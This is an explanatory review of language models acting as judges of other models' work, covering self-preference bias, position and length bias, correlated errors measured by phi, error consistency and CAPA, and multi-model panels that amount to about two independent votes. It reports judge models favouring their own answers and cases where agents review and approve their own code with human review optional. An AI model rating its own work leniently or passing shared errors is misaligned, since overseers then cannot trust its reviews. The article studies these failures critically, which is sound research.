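# Correlated errors and self-preference when language models evaluate each other's work

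## How language models review language models' work

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers also use these models to assess text, and more and more of that text is itself written by language models. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The generator is the model that produced the work, for instance a chatbot that answered a question about interest rates. The judge, or reviewer, is the model that scores, compares, criticises or approves that work, for instance a second chatbot that marks the answer right or wrong. The same model often fills both roles.

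### The forms a review takes

Much of the standard method comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which describes three set-ups. In single-answer grading, the judge model reads a question and one answer and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt for the judge to compare the answer with. The number of pairs in pairwise comparison grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

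*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives a typical example of a pairwise comparison. A user asked for a list of blue items. OpenAI's GPT-4 said that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten items. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo listed ten items without a preamble. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own.

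Neither list is wrong, so only taste can settle that disagreement. Many tasks, however, have a ground truth (a standard of correctness that does not depend on the judge), such as an answer key, a test run or a set of human labels. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks chosen because they have a ground truth: maths problems with numerical answers, multiple-choice questions of fact, and programs that pass or fail their tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research largely on their own, ranks the available checks, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments next, and a model's opinion in the bottom band.

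A review can also be prose. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, added a model-written review to every paper in the full review phase of its 2026 main track. These reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Software teams mostly work with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone must accept before they take effect. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the AI company Anthropic presents a reviewer that comments on pull requests and leaves the approval to a person.

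Other teams let models approve changes as well as review them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose code was written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent (a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises until all the agent reviewers approve. Human review is optional. The open-source project PyTorch now lets a model approve pull requests from its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The design follows a system at Meta that automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review.

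### Where models judge, and why

Code review and paper review are the visible cases. Chen and colleagues list several others: benchmarks that rank models against each other, self-refinement (a model criticises and rewrites its own draft), the oversight of AI systems, and training. In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward and the generator is adjusted to get higher rewards, so the judge's mistaken preferences can pass into the next model.

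A judge built for training also differs from one built for daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's training-time checks are free to raise false alarms because they are meant to catch as many errors as possible. OpenAI's deployed code reviewer misses some errors in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. GitHub made a similar choice for its Copilot reviewer, which leaves no comment in 29% of its reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. A developer who gets no comment cannot tell from that alone whether the code was free of errors or the reviewer missed something.

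People use models as reviewers mainly because there is too much to read. AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and recruited over 28,000 committee members to handle them. Biswas and colleagues report that its model-based system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 each, without replacing any human reviewers. Reviewers also use models on their own initiative. ICLR (2026), another large conference, ran two detectors on all 76,139 of its reviews and told the responsible area chairs which ones both detectors had marked as entirely model-written.

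In software, too, output is growing faster than people can review it. At Meta, Udmalpet, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of code in each change a person submitted had grown 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer had grown 51%, while the share that got a timely review fell. Model review is not always cheap. Anthropic says its thorough version costs $15 to $25 per pull request on average and takes around 20 minutes. Engineers' attention is in short supply, and at Anthropic their code output had tripled in a year.

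By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. By March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request.

The model that reviews a piece of work is often the model that wrote it, or one from the same family. A model family is a group of models from one developer or built on one base model, such as the five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, that Chen and colleagues tested. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex's generator and reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". Since August 2026, Copilot's reviewer has given full reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers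 and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and the responses don't show whether the same model, or the same session, wrote and reviewed the code.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, though 58% described understanding the intent of such code without every detail. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, which found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

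### Order and length

Two habits of model judges have nothing to do with who wrote a text, but an experimenter can easily mistake them for favouritism.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. The test is harsh, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Still, if an experimenter always put the judge's own answer first, a bias of that size would look like a strong preference for its own work.

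The usual control for position bias is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, the experimenter records a tie. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders. Chen and colleagues are slightly more lenient. They also count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, and only contradictory wins become a tie. Under both rules, a judge with a strong position bias produces mostly ties. Wataoka and colleagues instead average the probability the judge assigns to each answer over the two orders.

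Swapping the order of the answers does not correct length bias (also "verbosity bias"), the tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better, because it doesn't change their length. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

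Later models have the same problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found them even more vulnerable to length than to order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one developer's models may not work on another's. Length bias can also be mistaken for self-preference. A family that writes long answers and rewards length will appear to favour itself, even if its models would reward another family's long answers just as much.

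### The 2023 evidence for "self-enhancement bias"

Zheng and colleagues were also the first in this literature to give the question of favouritism a name. Their test set, MT-bench, consists of 80 two-part questions. Six models answered them, and model judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The people cast around 3,000 votes. GPT-4's agreement with these voters did much to make model judges accepted. Leaving ties aside, it was 85% on the first part of each question, slightly higher than the 81% agreement among the humans. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are included.

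The paper borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the paper concluded that it "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. It added that a better experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later work mostly uses the term "self-preference" and separates cases where the judge's own answer was better from cases where it was not.

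### Four ways to the same approval

Suppose a generator writes a function that counts the days between two dates and treats every fourth year as a leap year. Most century years are not leap years, so 1900 had no 29 February. The function returns 29 days from 1 February to 1 March 1900, but the correct answer is 28. A test with those dates would reveal the error, but nobody has run one, and a judge approves the code after reading it.

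Perhaps the judge makes the same mistake. In that case, the code matches what it would have written, since it would have used the every-fourth-year rule too, and neither the style of the code nor the name on it matters. A different model might catch the error if it does not make the same one, and researchers can measure how often two models fail on the same items.

A judge may also know the correct leap-year rule, and state it if asked about the year 1900, yet approve the faulty function because the text is familiar. The variable names, comments and layout are the ones it would have produced. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If a model gave each successive word a one-in-four chance, the text has a perplexity of 4 for that model. "The cat sat on the mat" will have a lower perplexity than "the mat sat on the cat" for almost any model. Wataoka and colleagues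 suspect that judges mistake low perplexity for quality. If so, the leap-year function gets credit for being predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it. Rewriting the code in an unfamiliar style, with the bug left in, could then lead the judge to object to it.

The context of a review can also make a model more lenient. The request may arrive in the same conversation in which the model wrote the function, or the prompt may say that the model wrote it. If the model then treats the function as its own, it passes lines that it would have flagged in someone else's pull request. Researchers can detect this by submitting the same code in a new session, or by changing the stated author, and checking whether the verdict changes.

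Finally, the judge may be unable to tell whether the code is correct. The function could be buried in a change of several thousand lines, or the judge may answer inconsistently about whether century years are leap years. It has to return a verdict, so it guesses, and if it approves by default, the bug gets through. It would approve correct and flawed versions at about the same rate, whoever wrote them. A different style or a new session would not help it, but a worked solution or a test result would.

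When the same model reviews its own work in the same session, all four can be present at once. Even in simpler conditions they are hard to separate. In a small experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tries. None of the answers was its own, so authorship cannot explain the failures. Inability may explain some of them, but in one elementary case GPT-4 solved the problem correctly when asked separately. Telling it to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but in many cases its working repeated exactly the mistake in the answer under review. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference. Twenty tries with a 2023 model prove little about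 current models, but they suggest that a judge can pick up a mistake from the work it is reviewing. Comparing how two models score when tested separately would never reveal a shared error of that kind.

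## When two models make the same mistakes

Two models can make the same mistake even if neither has seen the other's work. Their errors are correlated if they fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. Counting how often both are right or both are wrong is not enough to show this, because that count also depends on how accurate the models are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If each is right only half the time, the total is 50%.

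### Measuring shared error

Suppose a generator and a judge separately answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 4 questions (20% of 20). Instead both fail on 10, and on 6 of those they pick the same wrong option.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 70 | 10 |
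| Generator wrong | 10 | 10 (same wrong option on 6) |

Phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to the two models' records of right and wrong answers. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and b is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

In the example, φ = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same questions.

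Error consistency comes from research that compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are right or wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where the expected share, for independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The generator and the judge match on 80 questions and independence predicts 68, so k = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. That equals φ because the two models are equally accurate. For models of unequal accuracy the two measures differ.

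Neither measure depends on which wrong answers the models gave. In a review this matters a great deal, since a judge with a different wrong answer in mind will still reject the generator's. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It keeps the shape of the formula for k but changes both of its ingredients:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

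expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

Here p₁(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o, the sum is over all of a question's options, p̄₁ is the average probability that the first model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is based on the assumption that when independent models err, they spread their choices evenly over the wrong options.

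If only the models' final choices are available, each choice counts as a probability of 1. The generator and the judge choose the same option on 76 of the 100 questions (70 correct, 6 wrong). If they were independent, their expected rate of agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. If the two models had never picked the same wrong option, φ and k would still be 0.375, but CAPA would fall to 0.13.

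Using the probabilities shows that two models are similar even when small differences lead them to choose different options. For example, one model may favor an option 51 to 49 while another favors the alternative by the same margin. But an uncertain model can score well below 1 even when compared with itself, so values from the two versions of CAPA are not comparable.

### What shared errors do to a verdict

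Suppose the judge grades the generator's 100 answers by comparing them with its own and accepts only those that match. It accepts 6 of the 20 wrong answers. If the models' errors were independent, it would accept about 1.3, because both models would be wrong on 4 questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those. It also rejects 10 correct answers, compared with 16 if errors were independent. Shared errors therefore make the judge accept more answers, both right and wrong. About 8% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 2% for an equally accurate judge with independent errors.

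The generator scores 76, close to its true score of 80, because the 6 wrong answers the judge passed partly cancel the 10 correct ones it rejected. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

Whether the judge's mistakes raise or lower the generator's score depends on how good the generator is. A weaker generator might get 50 questions wrong, including 16 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong, and give the same wrong answer as the judge on 10 of those 16. The judge then passes 10 wrong answers and rejects 4 correct ones, so the generator scores 56 instead of 50. A stronger generator might get just 5 questions wrong, all of which the judge also gets wrong, and give the same answer as the judge on 4 of them. The judge then rejects 15 correct answers and passes 4 wrong ones, so the generator scores 84 instead of 95.

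Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real test results. They took the answers of several hundred models from two public leaderboards and chose the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as a judge. They then used the judge's answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The inflation was especially large for weaker models from the judge's own developer or architecture.

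This test isolates the effect of shared errors. The judges did not read the solutions or know who had written them, so neither familiar style nor a preference for their own work can explain the result. But the test also simplifies reviewing. A judge that reads the work may notice a flaw in an answer it would have given itself, or may pick up a mistake it would not have made alone, as GPT-4 did in the small maths experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Goel and colleagues reported that judges that read free-text answers also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

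### How often models coincide when they are wrong

The leaderboard data also show how common shared errors are. One set, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 openly available models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, covers 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers were the same. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. (In the worked example the figure is 6 out of 10, the same as the HELM average.)

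Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Some pairs made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Using one to check the other would have been almost useless.

This statistic covers only cases where both models fail. It does not show how often that happens, so two models that rarely fail together can still have a high rate. Both the rate and the frequency of joint failures matter for a review.

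The same study included a task without an answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. For a typical pair of models from different developers, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Such ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so two models that deviate from the human rating in the same way are not always wrong.

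To find out which models' errors coincide most, Kim and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, the predicted rate for an average pair was 40%. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. The rate was also higher for models of similar size, and it rose by about 5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

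On HELM, where information on architecture was not consistently available, accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy made the same mistake about 14 points more often, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Choosing a judge from a different developer would therefore remove only a small part of the 27-point gap between the average pair and chance. The characteristics in the regression explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, which leaves much of it unexplained.

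### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues found a similar result with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They then averaged each model's CAPA with the others in its group, excluding those from the same developer so that direct copying would not distort the result. The more accurate groups had higher average CAPA on both sets and within individual subjects.

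If the trend holds, the models people most want as reviewers are also the most likely to share a strong generator's errors. A stronger judge may still catch more errors in total, because it may make far fewer mistakes, even if it shares a larger fraction of them with the generator. But the trend means that a better judge helps less than its accuracy suggests.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the similarity. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, so a misconception common on the web can end up in many of them. Many developers also train on the output of other models, a practice known as distillation, which can pass on those models' mistakes. Shared methods are another possible reason. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following requests. In a preliminary check, using a different architecture,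 Mamba, did not seem enough to make models more diverse. The effect of shared architecture in Kim and colleagues' regression is hard to interpret, because many models on that leaderboard are adapted from someone else's base model and may have inherited its training as well as its design.

A third possible explanation is that capable models may converge on similar internal representations of the world, whoever builds them. Both research groups cite evidence for this. But convergence explains shared knowledge more easily than shared errors, because models can become more accurate and still make different mistakes. No one has isolated the cause of the shared errors. That would require making a model less like the others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

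### Hard questions, tempting options and faulty keys

Some of the similarity may come from the questions themselves rather than from common training. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions in the worked example are so easy that neither model ever fails, and that the other 40 are so hard that each model independently fails half the time. Each model gets 20 wrong, and both fail on 10. This is the same overlap as in the example, with φ at 0.375, but here it comes entirely from differences in how hard the questions are.

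Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for this objection in an analysis of the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Errors appeared strongly correlated across most pairs of models when the baseline left out difficulty. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations substantially and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

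That may not be the refutation it appears to be, as the same paper explains. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the method infers difficulty from how many models fail. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the shared errors become part of the baseline instead of counting as excess correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation among those models became visible when they added other developers' models to the data. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

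Jo and colleagues think the HELM models are too alike to show whether there is real dependence between models' errors. They see evidence of some dependence on Hugging Face, where models fell into two clusters according to who had built them and from what, rather than which subjects they were good at. Goel and colleagues had checked difficulty in another way and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty explained their trend.

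Someone who relies on the review in the example gets 6 wrong answers that the judge passed, whether the cause is shared training or the difficulty of the questions, but the remedy depends on the cause. If only one model family has the blind spot, a judge from another family may catch the errors. If a question is too hard for every model, changing the judge achieves little, and only an outside check such as a test run or an expert will help. Human work can have the same problem, since programs that separate teams write to one specification can also fail together.

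Some wrong options are also more attractive than others. CAPA treats all wrong answers alike, as do the chance rates of Kim and colleagues, who acknowledge this as a limitation. If one wrong option on each question draws about three quarters of all wrong answers, two unrelated models that both err will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as in the example.

This could also produce part of the trend with capability. On a question with ten options, two weak models that both err at random have a one-in-nine chance of choosing the same wrong answer. Two strong models that can each rule out all but the same two wrong options will choose the same one half the time when both err. Their knowledge makes their errors more alike, which raises their similarity as measured by CAPA.

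Answer keys also contain mistakes. Suppose the key was faulty for 3 of the 6 questions on which generator and judge gave the same "wrong" answer, and both models were right. Without those questions, φ falls from 0.375 to 0.29 and CAPA from 0.31 to 0.20. Faulty keys affect the best models most, because a larger share of their few recorded errors comes from the key. The effect varies from test to test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of a set of estimation problems that flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those problems changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error had another source.

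Multiple-choice tests can also distort measures of shared errors, because models may prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was this letter preference, and it depended mostly on one very small model. When Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every position, barely any pattern beyond overall skill remained. A preference for certain letters is not evidence of how a model will review a program or an essay.

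### Measurements on newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still share errors, though the measured size of the effect depends on how a study corrects for tempting wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is not corrected for tempting options, and several of the hardest questions were unfair. Two concerned an official resolution that the models had not been given, and one listed "thirty percent (10%)" as an option.

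The models' answers also clustered by capability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manrique and colleagues conclude that similar competence matters more than shared training. But they clustered the models by raw agreement, so accuracy alone could produce this grouping. Two unrelated models with the accuracies of Opus and Gemini would choose the same option on about 79% of the questions, compared with about 71% for two with the accuracies of Opus and Sonnet.

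A larger study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), does correct for tempting wrong options. Tieman and Markou had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. They object that CAPA also rewards agreement on correct answers, which is harmless. They instead measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the worked example, that is 6 out of 30. They then subtract the rate expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are.

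The average pair scored about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This excess is modest, and part of it may come from question difficulty. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model raise the score. The version of the worked example with 60 easy and 40 hard questions, plus one tempting option on each, would also score 0.14 without any link between the models.

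Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models fail together. Differences in the meaning of two models' answers to open-ended prompts did not help, since the excess was 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. A better predictor was how differently the two models put their text together, which they measured by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. The excess fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way improves reviews.

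The most demanding correction comes from Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from the failures of the other 16. They then counted only the joint failures beyond what that difficulty predicted, giving more weight to easy questions. A second measure counted how often both models chose the same wrong answer, beyond what the appeal of each option predicted. Both measures still showed significant links between models' errors, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different developers. If anything, the method undercounts shared errors, because an error common to all 18 models would have counted as difficulty.

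Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 other questions, in law and business. The stronger the link between a judge and a generator, the less reliable the judge's approvals of that generator were compared with its approvals overall. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for both measures, and about 0.45 when the researchers repeated the test with maths problems. φ, which measures the ordinary correlation of errors, barely predicted this drop in reliability (0.06), so it may be a poor guide to which judge to avoid.

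The result depends on the method of measurement, though. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the first measure's correlation dropped to 0.29 in law and business and to 0.03 in maths. A weak generator also gives a judge more wrong answers to approve, which makes the approvals less reliable even if the two models don't make the same errors.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, on 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic's Claude family sometimes gave the same wrong answer while both scored high on confidence. All four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but they are a reason not to treat confident agreement between two developers' models as proof that an answer is correct.

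Models can also make similar errors outside multiple choice, where there are no tempting options or preferred answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training were excluded. The paper contrasts this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people who answered the same questions, and all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when a likely event fails to happen.

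The study of small models' estimates more directly compares two answers from one model with answers from two different models. The models gave rough numerical estimates of quantities. Across four data sets, one with only 15 questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, while those of answers from different models correlated at between 0.37 and 0.60. Models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other models. On this kind of problem, a second model's answer was more independent than a second answer from the first model, but its errors still tended to be in the same direction.

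## How many independent opinions a panel of models contains

If one judge shares the generator's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several judges and follow the majority. The reasoning comes from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If all jurors have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time, a jury of nine 90%, and a jury of 25 about 98%. When the probability is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single juror. For example, nine jurors who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority in only 27% of cases.

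### What happens when errors are not independent

Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time overall, but the items are of two kinds. On 80% of the items, each judge is right 80% of the time. On the other 20%, which contain some trap, each is right only 30% of the time. If the judges err independently within each kind, the majority is right on 98% of the ordinary items and 10% of the traps, or about 80% of all items. It would be right on 90% if each judge had the same 70% chance on every item, independently of the others. Extra judges don't help, because a larger panel gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the traps wrong, which still comes to 80%.

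A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys expresses this loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. The formula defines n_eff as the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of the k correlated votes. In the example with the traps, φ is 0.19 and the nine judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent votes. With φ at 0.391, a value measured on real judges, they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so at φ = 0.391 adding more judges can't raise n_eff above about 2.6.

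The result measures redundancy, not accuracy, so nine judges that answered by independent coin tosses would count as nine votes. The formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated.

### Nine judges, seven families

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their task was natural language inference. In two of the three data sets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer. Kohli used 1,000 items from each set, divided equally among low,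 medium and high disagreement between annotators.

Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers and are scored against a fixed key.

| Test | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
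| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three language-inference sets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would have achieved. The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin within the noise. Accuracy there rose when Kohli left out any one of six of the nine judges.

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimity is still informative, because the judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine gave the same label, while accuracy was only 63.1% when at least one judge dissented.

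Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' output more random barely changed the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using judges from different developers also helped little. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

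### How much of the shortfall comes from the items

The example with the traps shows that hard items alone can make the judges' errors correlate, so Kohli tried to control for difficulty by sorting the items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Within each group, Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each label, given the correct label, and then simulated judges who voted independently at those rates. The prediction of 94.0% for MNLI comes from this simulation, so it already allows for difficulty as humans experience it. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups instead of three. With ten groups, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained across the data sets.

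In a second check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves any correlation due to difficulty. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

Both checks assume that the items people disagree on are also the ones that are hard for models. But an item can be easy for people and still mislead every model, and the simulation would then count the resulting errors as dependence between judges. Like the leaderboard data that Jo and colleagues analysed, the simulation can't distinguish a shared blind spot from a hard question.

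The answer key is a more serious problem. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 came from the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same answer as the panel. Many of these errors are therefore defensible readings that a minority of annotators shared.

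Ambiguity does not explain most of the result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. It was worth even fewer on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. All nine judges leaned towards whichever RewardBench answer came first, which may have added to the correlation.

People also fall well short of full independence on these items. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the 100 available. The draws for a given item are independent of each other, so the shortfall from ten votes must come entirely from some items being more ambiguous than others. Nine annotators simulated this way would be worth roughly 3.9 to 5.5 votes, which is a fairer benchmark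 for a panel of nine models than nine full votes. By that standard the panel loses between a third and three fifths of its possible independence, rather than the three quarters that Kohli reports.

### Larger and newer panels

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement on the same three data sets with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

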